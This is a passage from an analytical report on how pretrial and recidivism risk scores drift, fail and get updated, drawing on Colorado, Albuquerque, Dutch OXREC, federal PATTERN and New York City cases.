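Whether a score overpredicts or underpredicts also depends on the period. The younger participants grew up while major types of arrest in Chicago were falling by at least two-thirds. Many of those trends have since levelled off or reversed. A score trained in a quiet decade and used in a violent one would underpredict risk, and judges would then release people who were riskier than their scores indicated. Montana and colleagues add that judges who formed their ideas in an earlier period may make the same mistake, but no one has yet tested judges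 the way this study tested models.

### "Zombie predictions" and bail reform

A new law can distort a risk score on the day it takes effect, while social change takes years to do so. *Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) argues that many pretrial tools make "zombie predictions" because their training data come from older bail systems. Reforms often bring reminders and other help that make people more likely to return to court. A tool trained on defendants without such help will overstate the risk of defendants who have it, and judges who rely on the tool may jail people whom the reform made safe to release.

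Their main example is the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT). Its developers began with 2,000 defendants from ten counties, although they used only 1,315 of them to build the model, according to Stanford Law School (2019). The CPAT adds points for 12 facts, such as having no phone or having another case pending, and sorts people into four categories. The developers reported how often people in each category had succeeded, which gives these projected failure rates:

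| CPAT category | Points | Projected to miss court | Projected to have a new charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0–17 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 18–37 | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 38–50 | 23% | 31% |
| 4 (highest) | 51–82 | 49% | 42% |

Colorado changed its bail law in 2013. In Denver that year, 20 percent of people in the top risk category missed court, compared with a projected 49 percent. Koepke and Robinson take the gap as a sign that the risk tool had become outdated.

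Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If a tenth of the 1,315 people were in the top category, the 49 percent figure would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. But the projection comes from ten counties before the reform and the outcome from Denver alone after it, so both the place and the law changed. Denver's defendants were already distributed differently across the four categories in 2012, before the reform. A different mix would not by itself change the rate within a category, but it suggests that Denver's defendants, or the way its staff scored them, differed from the sample from the start. Isolating the effect of the reform would require comparing Denver's top category in 2012 with the same category in 2013.

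Trials show that reminders reduce missed court dates. In the Santa Clara experiment described earlier, text messages cut warrants for missed court dates by a fifth. A reduction of that size would lower the rate in Denver's top category from 49 to 39 percent, about a third of the way to 20 percent. Even a 50 percent reduction, the upper end of the range that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research gives for reminders, would leave the rate near 25 percent. Either Denver's defendants received much more help than a text message, or something other than the reform explains much of the gap.

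Data on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) fit the zombie argument better, but only for missed court dates. Their rate fell below projection, while the rate of new crimes was only slightly below projection. This would be expected if the reforms worked mainly by getting people to hearings, since a court reminder helps someone appear but doesn't prevent theft. A tool like the CPAT, which assigns a single risk category for both outcomes, could then be outdated for one and still accurate for the other, and a judge couldn't tell from the category.

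### Albuquerque through the pandemic

Defendants can also miss court more often than projected. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, adopted the PSA for felony cases in June 2017 and kept it through the pandemic. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) followed 22,387 cases in which a defendant spent time out of jail before the case ended, and divided them by the date they opened.

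| When the case opened | Missed court |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2020 | 19.7% |
| 15 March 2020 to 5 May 2023 | 29.7% |
| After 5 May 2023 | 33.5% |

Neither the share of people with new criminal charges nor the share with new violent charges changed significantly. If defendants had become less reliable in general, those shares might have risen too. The likelier cause is a change in court practice. In March 2022 the state's Supreme Court ordered regular status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. The court data contain 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in the following two years.

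When a court schedules more hearings per case, the missed-court rate rises even if defendants' behavior doesn't change, because missing any one hearing counts as a failure. If a defendant has a 10 percent chance of missing each hearing, independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one is 19 percent with two hearings and 34 percent with four.

The status hearings cannot explain any rise in the first two years of the middle period, which came before the order. The pandemic is an obvious other explanation. The last row is much weaker evidence than the other two. The study ends in June 2023 and includes only finished cases, so that row covers less than two months and only cases that ended very quickly.

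Through all this, the PSA continued to sort people in the right order. These are the results for all periods together:

| PSA score for missing court | Cases | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,176 | 11% |
| 2 | 3,651 | 16% |
| 3 | 5,578 | 24% |
| 4 | 3,425 | 30% |
| 5 | 3,495 | 38% |
| 6 | 2,062 | 45% |

The counts behind the table imply an AUC of about 0.66, which is typical for a pretrial tool. Combining the periods could hide weak performance in one of them, but a score that had stopped working during the pandemic could hardly have produced rates that change so evenly from one score to the next. The rate at each score did become outdated. By 2022, a smaller share of people with a score of 3 came back to court than in 2018, so a judge relying on the 2018 figure would have been too optimistic. Koepke and Robinson's argument would have led a judge to expect the old figure to be too pessimistic.

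The county's decision rule, which recommends a level of supervision, performed less well than the score. People in the second, third and fourth levels missed court at almost identical rates, between 28.6 and 29.3 percent. Stricter supervision may have worked, bringing riskier people down to the same rate as safer ones. Or the rule may have assigned supervision mostly by the risk of new crime, making it a poor guide to who needed help getting to court. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because people were not assigned to levels at random.

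### A new law that left the outcomes alone

Maryland is a useful comparison because its bail law changed a great deal, apparently without increasing missed court dates or new arrests. Since 2017, judges there have had to set bail according to what will bring defendants back to court and what they can pay, though judges can still hold dangerous people without bail. Jelveh and Becker, who detected no such increase, found that the reform initially raised releases by about 10 percentage points and cut the share of defendants jailed for unpaid bail by about 13 points. Both effects roughly doubled as the reform matured, and bail amounts fell by more than 70 percent.

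Jelveh and Becker did not test a risk score, but a score whose average predictions matched Maryland's old failure rates would presumably have stayed close to the new rates. A small increase could have gone undetected. Opponents of the reform would have predicted a rise in failure rates, while anyone who expected it to make old scores too pessimistic would have predicted a fall.

The mix of people released also changed, even though the average stayed steady. Predicted risk of rearrest influenced how much money judges demanded before the reform and whom they held without bail afterward. The released group therefore gained people who could not have paid bail and lost some of the riskiest people. A score could remain calibrated for such a group while its AUC fell, as in the earlier example of the diversion program.

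### Colorado again: when the ranking fails

A later study of the CPAT gives a different account of what went wrong in Colorado. *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) tested the tool on 3,386 post-reform cases from 2015 and 2016 in seven counties, with 45 percent of the cases coming from Denver.

If the tool were making zombie predictions, people should have done better overall than projected. The expected figures in this table come from applying the original failure rates to the new mix of categories.

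| Outcome | Expected from original rates | Actual, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court, any absence | 24% | 30% |
| Missed court, absences that led to a warrant or other formal sanction | 24% | 20% |
| New arrest | 27% | 29% |

The tool was now underpredicting missed court if its developers had counted every absence in 2012, and slightly overpredicting it if they had counted only absences that drew a formal sanction. Neither error is close to the drop from 49 to 20 percent in Denver's top category.

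However, the scores had almost lost their ability to rank people by risk. If each category had kept its original rate of missed court dates, the AUC for that outcome would have been about 0.71. Terranova and Ward measured 0.54, barely better than guessing, though a later comparison in the same report gives 0.59. The AUC for new arrests was also 0.54.

A tool that cannot rank people by risk will appear to make zombie predictions in its top category. Suppose that 24 percent of defendants miss court and the score is worthless. About 24 percent of the people in each category will then miss court. Anyone who looks only at the top category will see a rate far below the projected 49 percent and may credit the reform, although defendants overall are no more reliable than before. The lowest category shows the problem, because 24 percent would miss court there instead of the projected 5 percent. A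 successful reform would have lowered the rates in both categories. With an overall rate near the projection and an AUC of 0.54, the Colorado data look more like the result of a weak score than of a successful reform that made the score outdated.

The reason the tool was weak is less certain. Moving it to new counties can't explain most of the decline, because 84 percent of the new cases came from counties that had also supplied the original data. The reform may have changed which facts mattered. When Terranova and Ward re-estimated the weights, a pending case fell from 13 points to 2 and a past prison sentence from 10 to 1, while an active warrant rose from 5 to 9. But the tool ranked people no better with the new weights than with the old ones.

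That last result suggests that the CPAT may never have been as good as its developers reported. They chose its 12 facts from 177 candidates. Even if none of the 177 were related to missing court, about nine would have passed the usual test of statistical significance by chance. A tool that includes such facts looks more accurate on the 1,315 people used to build it than on anyone else, with or without a new law. Only a test on new defendants from the same counties before 2013 could have distinguished this effect from real change.

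The study nevertheless reports that the CPAT "validated", because it counts any AUC between 0.50 and 0.75 as normal for a validated pretrial tool. On a second scale in the same report, even "fair" performance requires an AUC of at least 0.55. A county official who knew only that the state's tool had been validated would therefore know very little about whether to use it.

The same project also shows how a change of records can look like a change in behavior. In 2015 and 2016, it counted new arrests from criminal history records, and 29 percent of defendants had one. In a 2018–19 pilot of a revised tool, it counted new charges from court records instead, and 20 percent had one. Terranova and Ward explain that criminal history records can count several arrest events for one charge. Missed court dates also fell between the two samples, from 30 to 23 percent, so defendants' behavior may have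 improved, but the nine-point difference between new arrests and new charges is not reliable evidence that crime fell.

### Moving a score to another place

When a county adopts a score developed elsewhere, its defendants, policing and court practices all differ from those the score was built on. Some scores have still predicted well in a new place. Indiana adapted Ohio's points-based pretrial tool, and in five Indiana counties its AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.72. About 4 percent of people in the low-risk category missed court, compared with 13 percent in the moderate category and 25 percent in the high one.

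Bernalillo County used the PSA only for felonies, while most places use it for lesser charges too. Still, 89 percent of people there with the lowest score, 1, came to court, close to the success rate of about 90 percent that the tool's developers had reported. The match is partly a coincidence, because the county's figure averages the calmer years before 2020 with the later ones.

High scores for new crime need to be read with more care, because only about 30 percent of people with the top score had a new charge before their case ended. Only 18 percent had a new felony charge, and fewer than 3 percent had one of the three most serious grades of felony. People with the violence flag had new violent charges at roughly twice the rate of people without it (8.7 percent compared with 4.0 percent), but more than nine in ten of them had no such charge. Both results fit Sampson's warning that a tool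 can pick out the riskiest people in a group even when they do not pose a high risk.

Age, one of the factors the PSA uses, seems to have lost its predictive value in New Mexico. The tool adds two points for new arrest if a defendant is 22 or younger, but age had almost no correlation with new criminal charges in Bernalillo County, in either this study or the county's first one in 2021. Severson and Ferguson suggest that the county may need to score age differently. Without those two points, the new-arrest score for the 21-year-old shoplifter in the first section would fall from 5 to 4.

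The correlation alone is weak evidence for that change. Young people have had less time to collect convictions and missed court dates, which the PSA counts separately from age. Among people with clean records, 21-year-olds may be riskier than 45-year-olds. The two age groups could still have equal rates of new charges overall, because more of the 45-year-olds have long records. The points for age are meant to capture the difference in risk between younger and older people with similar records. To find out whether they still do, an analyst would have to compare defendants of different ages whose records are alike.

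The PSA's results also differ between places. In Albuquerque, it did fairly well at separating people who missed court from those who appeared, but it did poorly in the Dane County trial. Both counties began using it in mid-2017, so the formula's age doesn't explain the difference. The counties differ in many other ways, including that Dane County also scored people with misdemeanor charges. Neither county could have used the other's results to predict how well the tool would work on its own defendants.

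## When the tool itself is faulty: reported failures and what they show

A risk score can also be wrong from its first day, because someone programmed it incorrectly or trained it on mislabelled data. Government reviewers have documented two such cases in detail, one in the Dutch probation service and one in US federal prisons. Both tools use recorded facts to predict the risk of new crime, as bail scores do, and can affect how long people stay locked up, though neither is used to set bail.

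### Swapped formulas in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether treatment would make a new offence less likely. Since 2018, its staff have had to complete OXREC, a tool from Oxford University, as part of that advice. OXREC uses 13 facts, including age, income, neighborhood and drug use, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. For offences of any kind, a chance below 30 percent counts as low, 30 to 50 percent as medium, and above 50 percent as high. Staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

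*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, found that the probation service had never run OXREC correctly. OXREC has one formula for people in prison and another for everyone else, and the software swapped them. Suppose two men have identical records, and the correct formulas give 52 percent for the one in prison and 45 percent for the other. The software would reverse these scores, moving the prisoner from high to medium risk and the other man from medium to high.

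The software also treated anyone held for less than six months as if they were not in prison. Because of the swap, these people got the right formula by accident. Someone had entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. By itself, that mistake would lower a risk estimate of 40 percent to about 38 percent.

Other errors came from deliberate choices. The original tool counted severe mental illness, such as psychosis, but the Dutch data used to test it had no record of this, so the software scores everyone as if they had no such illness and understates the risk of people who do. The service also left out migration background to avoid discrimination. It did this by giving everyone 30.75 percent of the points for that factor, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners in the training data who had a migration background. The inspectorate objects that removing a factor properly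 means re-estimating the weights of all the others.

To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of facts through the intended calculation and the service's version.

| Risk category from the service's version | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are shares of combinations, not people, so a combination that describes hardly anyone counts as much as a common one. If the simulation treated severe mental illness as a yes-or-no factor, half of the combinations included it, a far higher share than among real clients. Also, three of the tool's four categories for time in detention are for people held at least six months, whose risk the swap understates. But the service also assesses suspects and convicted people outside prison, whose risk the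 swap overstates. Most of the simulated errors understated risk, but the balance among real clients could be different.

Nobody knows how many decisions the faults changed. Staff always made the final assessment, and no one can reconstruct their judgement afterwards, according to the government's reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). Westerik, responding for the probation service, told reporters that wrong releases or longer sentences were possible but very unlikely (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OXREC result.

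The faults lasted more than seven years. The inspectorate warned the service in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026. It had too few software tests to catch the swap. The tool's formulas had been public since 2019, so a programmer could have found the error by calculating one case by hand and comparing the result with the computer's.

The service had the formula validated before adopting it. Researchers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found an AUC of 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. It also overpredicted reoffending, so they lowered everyone's predicted risk by the same factor. But the test could not reveal mistakes in the software that the service installed later. That software never performed the calculation the researchers tested, so the AUC of 0.68 does not measure its accuracy.

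### Typing errors and mislabelled data in US prisons

The First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, lets prisoners earn credits towards early release by taking part in approved programs if their risk is low enough. The Justice Department commissioned a points-based score called PATTERN to decide who qualifies. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again or returned to federal custody within three years of release, with a separate prediction for violent crime. The Bureau of Prisons began using version 1.2 in January 2020.

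The law also requires a yearly review. The department hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, who found errors within months. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists three mistakes in the published points and one in a cut-off. For example, the table for violent crime by women gave 20 points instead of 10 for the longest criminal records. Medium risk began at 20 points, so a woman could reach it on her criminal record alone, before any deductions for completing programs. These typing errors put 1,745 people in the wrong risk level.

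The data the developers used to set the points had deeper errors. The developers meant to count the programs each prisoner completed but counted those the prisoner took part in. They also counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed program. Many facts, including age, described prisoners on the day they left, although staff score prisoners throughout their sentences. When the reviewers corrected the data and repeated the analysis, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

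They then applied both sets of weights to the 130,669 people in federal custody on 28 November 2020. About 11 percent of men and 10 percent of women changed risk level. Many of these changes did not affect eligibility for credits, which requires being in one of the lowest two of the four risk levels.

| | Lower risk with corrected weights | Higher risk with corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk with weights in use | 58,549 | 2,585 |
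| Higher risk with weights in use | 2,893 | 66,642 |

The errors made 2,893 people ineligible who would have qualified under the corrected weights, and made 2,585 eligible who would not have. The total number of eligible people hardly changed, partly because the reviewers chose the new cut-offs to keep each level about the same size. Anyone who monitored only the totals would have missed more than 5,000 misclassified people.

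Checking ranking accuracy would not have exposed the errors either, because the faulty version had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 in its original tests and the corrected version later had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. Two sets of weights can rank a whole population about equally well and still put many of the people near a cut-off on different sides of it.

According to the National Institute of Justice, the errors did not affect anyone's ability to earn credits during this period, because the pandemic had stopped most programs. But the Bureau was also using PATTERN as one factor in deciding which prisoners to move to home confinement, and the review does not report how the errors affected those decisions.

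Repairing the tool took longer than finding the errors. The review, as first published in January 2021, said that all 14,170 people whose level had changed would be reassessed. A revised version limited this to the 1,745 people affected by typing errors, because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. A year later, GPB (2022) reported that 14,000 people were still waiting. The department planned to introduce the corrected tool in early May 2022, according to Michigan Public (2022).

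Problems with scoring PATTERN by hand affected even more people. When the Bureau recalculated staff's results by computer, more than 20 percent of prisoners came out at a different risk level from the one on file. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that mismatches were most common for complicated items, such as disciplinary records. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. This would have prevented most arithmetic mistakes, but the Dutch case shows that one programmer's mistake can alter every score if the software isn't tested.

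### Can staff tell when a score is wrong?

Agencies often respond to fears about faulty tools by promising that a person will make the final decision. The best evidence that this can help comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from public records. A technical fault then corrupted some of the inputs, so workers sometimes saw scores too high or too low.

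De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were responding to it. But they followed it less often when the score on the screen was wrong, even for very high scores, when they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The workers could do this without knowing about the fault because they could check the score against the caller's allegations and the family's records. However, the fault was an accident, not a planned experiment, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the workers' decisions.

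Dutch probation staff interviewed clients and gathered information about their lives, but the software did not show them how much each fact contributed to the OXREC risk score. A training podcast told them that their judgement was no more reliable than a coin toss. The software displayed the score just before asking for their final assessment, and they had to justify any departure from it. Some of the five staff members the inspectorate interviewed said the tool counted as much as their own estimate.

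Staff agreed with OXREC in 78 percent of their final assessments. This does not show how often they followed it, because nobody recorded what they would have concluded without it. They disagreed in the other 22 percent, or thousands of cases a year, and the faults still went unnoticed. Overriding a bad score can protect one person, but it exposes a fault only if someone collects the overrides and looks for a pattern. A manager who did this might have noticed, for instance, that staff kept raising prisoners' scores and lowering everyone else's.

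The Allegheny result is therefore a good argument for giving staff independent information and real freedom to disagree. It doesn't show that overrides improve decisions in general. Overriding a tool that works as intended can make decisions worse, as most judges' overrides did in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier.

### The case for better construction

Ludwig and Mullainathan blame such failures on the people who build, buy and regulate the tools. Developers make avoidable mistakes, such as ignoring selective labels or the goals a score leaves out. Government buyers often lack the expertise to recognise a bad product, and no regulator makes developers prove that a tool works before a court uses it. On this view, badly built tools are a reason to demand better ones and to regulate them.

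They also argue that a faulty algorithm is easier to repair than a fallible judge. The Dutch case strongly supports this. Once the inspectorate had the code, it could calculate what the tool would have predicted for every possible person, with and without the errors. The government conceded in its reply that no one can do the same for the staff's judgement. Correcting two swapped formulas also fixes every later score, whereas retraining thousands of people might change only some of their habits.

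PATTERN supports the argument for regulation. Its developers were experienced researchers working to a legal deadline, and a government shutdown had left them less time. Outside reviewers found their mistakes in the tool's first year because the law required a review. Nobody had to review OXREC regularly, and its faults lasted more than seven years.

But even a fault that is easy to repair may be left in place. The Bureau of Prisons kept using weights it knew to be faulty for more than a year because changing them required high-level approval. The probation service chose a published formula and commissioned a test on Dutch data, but still installed the formula incorrectly. Better procurement would not have been enough without checks on the finished software.

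### The case against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that many of the problems come from predictive optimization itself, their term for using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They examined eight such tools, including COMPAS and the Allegheny County score, and identified seven flaws that recur across very different fields. The table compares those flaws with the evidence from OXREC, PATTERN and the Dane County trial.

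| Recurring flaw | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions | Dane County's commissioners changed some bail decisions after seeing scores, but outcomes did not measurably improve |
| The recorded outcome differs from what matters | PATTERN predicts arrests and returns to custody, not crimes |
| The training data differ from the setting of use | OXREC's weights come from Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009 |
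| Social outcomes are hard to predict | OXREC's AUC was only 0.68 when researchers tested it on Dutch data |
| Performance differs between groups, and technical fixes do not resolve this | PATTERN still predicted unevenly by race after the reviewers corrected it |
| People cannot easily challenge a result | Dutch staff could not see which facts had raised a client's score |
| People may change their behavior to get a better score | Prisoners can lower their PATTERN scores by completing programs |

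The last row only weakly supports the argument. PATTERN is supposed to reward prisoners for completing programs, and the 2021 review found that people whose scores fell during their sentences were generally less likely to reoffend, even if some of them completed programs only for the points.

The row on unequal performance is much stronger evidence. The reviewers tested whether people of different races with the same corrected score had the same chance of reoffending, and found statistically significant differences in 28 of 48 tests. The general reoffending score overpredicted reoffending by 6 to 7 percent for Black women and underpredicted it by 12 to 15 percent for Native Americans. For Black men, it showed no significant error among those released in 2014 and 2015, but overpredicted by 2 percent for the 2016 group and 3 percent for the 2017 group. Correcting the code had not removed these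 differences, although even small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large. The Justice Department said the new version "will neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues".

Even with perfect software, OXREC would have other problems. Swedish and Dutch definitions differed for 11 of the 13 facts. For example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month in Sweden, but Dutch staff also count volunteering and caring for children. The inspectorate also considers income and neighborhood likely stand-ins for ethnicity, and Dutch law permits the use of such stand-ins only under strict conditions, which the service had not met. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had raised the concern about neighborhoods in 2020. The service replied that the neighborhood score changed predictions by an average of only 0 to 2 percentage points, but such a small effect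 is also a reason to leave the score out.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show how their tools avoid the seven flaws, rather than critics having to prove harm after each tool enters use. They argue that agencies justify these tools by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so if a tool cannot deliver them, agencies have no other justification for using it to decide people's futures.

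### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

The two sides disagree most clearly about scores trained on arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime. Suppose that 30 out of 100 defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit a new offence, and police arrest 12 of the 30 in the first neighborhood and 18 in the second. A score trained on these records will rate defendants in the second neighborhood as one and a half times as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate. The score would still pass a validation study, because the study would use the same arrest records.

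Some developers try to avoid this problem by predicting only violent arrests, on the theory that police respond to violence more consistently. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They compared arrest rates for Black and white offenders, using violent offences known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Which group was more likely to be arrested, and by how much, depended on the characteristics of the crime. Arrest rates also varied widely between places.

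This rules out a simple correction, such as lowering every Black defendant's predicted risk by the same amount. A correction that suits one type of crime or one city could make the scores worse for another. The study also cannot account for offences the police never learned about, so the full gap between crime and arrest remains unknown.

Ludwig and Mullainathan would see this as a reason to choose the outcome more carefully. A New York court, for example, could predict missed court dates, which depend much less on policing than arrests do. Wang and colleagues see it as evidence that the data often don't include what people care about, however skilled the developer. Both can be right, because a court that may consider only flight can avoid arrest data, while one that must also consider danger cannot avoid it as easily.

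### What should the alternative be?

Judges share many of the seven flaws, and their predictions are harder to test than a score's. So if a court has to predict danger anyway, Ludwig and Mullainathan have the better argument, at least where someone has shown that the score predicts better than local judges do.

Wang and colleagues have a stronger case where a court can achieve its goal without predicting what individuals will do. For example, a court can send text reminders to everyone, because a person who doesn't need one loses almost nothing by getting it. Needless jail is far more harmful, so a score that helps decide detention should have to meet a much higher standard of proof.

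While OXREC is suspended, staff still estimate each client's risk, and colleagues check their work. The Dutch ministry wants to bring the tool back once the service has fixed it, because it considers OXREC useful for consistency and efficiency. The ministry's reply includes no figures on whether the temporary method predicts reoffending any better than the faulty software did.

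## Updating and monitoring a score in use

Even a correctly built and installed score will go out of date. The court can correct the score's percentages, give recent cases more weight, retrain it, change the facts it uses, or withdraw it. The remedies that take less work address fewer kinds of change. Most remedies also depend on outcome data, which arrive late and never exist for people who stay in jail.

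### From recalibration to withdrawal

Recalibration changes the percentage attached to each score without changing the ranking, so it suits a change in the base rate. If the court re-estimates the rate at each score separately, recalibration also works when the rate has changed more at some scores than at others, as long as higher scores still mean higher risk. It cannot help when the facts used to compute the score no longer predict the outcome in the same way, as Montana and colleagues found in Chicago.

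To estimate how often people at each score miss court, a court needs enough finished cases at every score. If half the people at a score miss court, it takes about 400 cases to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. In New York City in 2014, 0.4 percent of cases fell into the riskiest score group. A county with the same mix and 2,000 cases a year would see eight such cases a year and need 50 years to reach 400. Small counties therefore have to merge scores or borrow data from courts that may work differently.

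Reweighting changes how much each past case counts when the model is refitted. If homeless defendants have grown from 5 to 10 percent of arrests, an analyst can count each old case involving a homeless person twice. This requires only the facts about new defendants, which are available on the day of arrest, but it assumes that homeless people behave as they did before. Analysts can also weight cases by age. With a half-life of two years, a case from eight years ago counts one-sixteenth as much as a new one. This suits gradual change in how the facts about defendants relate to outcomes, but it makes the estimates noisier. After a sudden change in the law, even last year's cases may reflect the old system.

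Retraining re-estimates every weight, so it can correct for a change in what the facts predict, but only once enough cases from after the change have finished. New York City's replacement tool shows how long that can take. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, describes a dataset that ran to the end of 2015. The builders trained the model on cases from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014. They left out all 131,708 cases from 2015 because they could follow some of them for only six months. Courts began using the tool in November 2019, when the newest training case was nearly six years old.

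Detained defendants complicate both recalibration and retraining. The developers of the New York score used a separate half of the 2009–2013 cases to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, and included those estimates in the average appearance rate for each score. If judges had detained people for good reasons that nobody recorded, these rates were too high.

Changing the predictors helps when one of them no longer predicts well or the model lacks one that matters. The old New York tool included whether a defendant had a job and whether they expected someone at the hearing. The new one drops both and uses how recently a defendant missed court, while the old tool included only whether there had ever been a warrant. The law can also force changes. New York expunged some marijuana convictions while the builders were finishing the new tool, and removing them changed fewer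 than 1 percent of recommendations. A fact that courts have never recorded is harder to add, because staff must collect it for years before anyone can learn what it predicts.

Withdrawing a score makes sense when it can no longer rank people, or while someone repairs a fault. Withdrawal can also be unavoidable, as in New York City, which stopped scoring defendants on 17 March 2020 when pandemic rules ended the interviews. Whether withdrawal would improve decisions depends on how well judges decide without the score, which is another reason to keep withholding it in a random share of cases.

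### On a schedule or on a signal?

A court could update its score every year or wait for a warning sign. The best recent comparison comes from consumer credit, not criminal justice. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to test ways of maintaining a model that predicts loan outcomes. One policy retrained the model every year on the previous three years of loans. Another first measured how much the facts about borrowers had changed since the previous year:

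- If they had changed little, it did nothing.
- If they had changed moderately, it recalibrated the model, but only if the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate.
- If they had changed a lot, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if accuracy had fallen.

Rahman and Tabassum measured the burden of updating by counting each recalibration as 1 unit and each retraining as 5, so nine years of annual retraining came to 45 units. Their preferred triggered policy reduced that total by about 73 percent, with only a modest loss of ranking accuracy and less fluctuation from year to year.

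The saving depends on the assumed costs. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the trigger levels after seeing all nine years, which a lender could not have done in advance. A model that was wrong by the same amount every year would score well on their measure of fluctuation.

The trigger has a worse problem in bail, where a reminder program can change how often people come to court without changing their ages or records. The trigger would then not fire, however inaccurate the percentages became. A court therefore has to track outcomes as well, including some that are known quickly. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment Validation Plan* includes checking whether released people attend their first court date, which the agency can do long before the case ends. The agency also tracks the distribution of scores and judges' decisions, and sends observers to hearings to note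 whether anyone mentions or disputes the assessment.

### Changing a rule only when the worst case is acceptable

Moving a threshold is riskier than correcting a percentage because the court has no record of what would happen under the new rule. For example, a court that has always flagged people with four points has no data on how they fare without a flag. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) proposes changing the rule only if the worst result consistent with the data and some stated assumptions is no worse than keeping the present rule.

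Suppose that 6 percent of people with three points, who get no flag, have a new violent arrest. If an analyst assumes that each extra point raises this rate by at most 2 percentage points, then at most 8 percent of people with four points would have such an arrest without a flag. If the rate for people with four points is 5 percent with the flag, removing it from 100 of them would cause at most three more violent arrests. Someone who considers a violent arrest 20 times as bad as a flag should remove the flag, because three arrests would be as bad as 60 flags and the change avoids 100. Someone who considers an arrest 50 times as bad should keep it, because three arrests would be as bad as 150 flags.

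Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases from the Dane County trial. The PSA raises its violence flag at four points, and in Dane County a flag automatically produces a recommendation for cash bail. Because the trial had a comparison group, the researchers could make assumptions about the effect of showing the PSA, which probably varies less between people than the risk of violence does. They found that the county could raise the threshold to six points, which would remove 95 percent of flags, if a new violent crime is less than 11 times as bad as a flag. Otherwise, the method keeps the threshold at four. Many people would put the ratio above 11, although the harm of a flag includes any needless time in jail that it causes.

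The data were too noisy to justify any change to the grid that turns the other two scores into a recommendation. Even the result for the flag uses an 80 percent confidence level, less strict than the usual 95 percent. The guarantee also assumes that future defendants resemble those in the trial. A county that has since changed its use of bail would need new data before relying on the guarantee.

### New York City: a better model or new cut-offs?

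New York City used its 2003 tool until late 2019. Ludwig and Mullainathan, whose colleagues helped build the replacement, present the change as proof of what a well-built tool can do. The share of Black defendants recommended for release on recognizance, meaning without bail or supervision, rose from 32 to 83.9 percent, and the share of white defendants rose from 41 to 83.5 percent.

Hardly any of that rise came from better prediction. On the same 2014 cases, the old score had an AUC of 0.670 and the new one 0.677. More than a decade after its introduction, the old score still ranked cases nearly as accurately as the best simple points table the builders could make.

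The share of people recommended for release rose from 34.8 to 88.4 percent because of how the new tool's builders set the cut-offs. They used a sample of 70,597 cases from 2014, in which 7,510 people had missed court. For each level of charge, they lowered the cut-off until the number of people expected to miss court, among those recommended for release, roughly matched the number who had actually missed it. Among released people with a favourable recommendation, 6.4 percent missed court under the old tool and 11.7 percent under the new one.

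The tool's builders say this would not increase missed court dates. Their calculation counts only people the tool recommends for release, so it holds only if nobody else misses court. The tool recommended against release on recognizance for about 5,000 people in the sample. If judges released half of them under supervision and a third of those missed court, that would add roughly 850 people, or 11 percent.

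The racial gap disappeared in a comparison of different defendants, those from 2014 under the old tool and those from 2019 and 2020 under the new one. When the builders applied both tools to the 2014 cases, the gap between white and Black defendants fell from 9.4 to 4.3 percentage points. Some narrowing is automatic when a tool recommends release for nearly everyone. In the 2014 cases, Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to go without a favourable recommendation under the old tool, and 1.5 times as likely under the new one.

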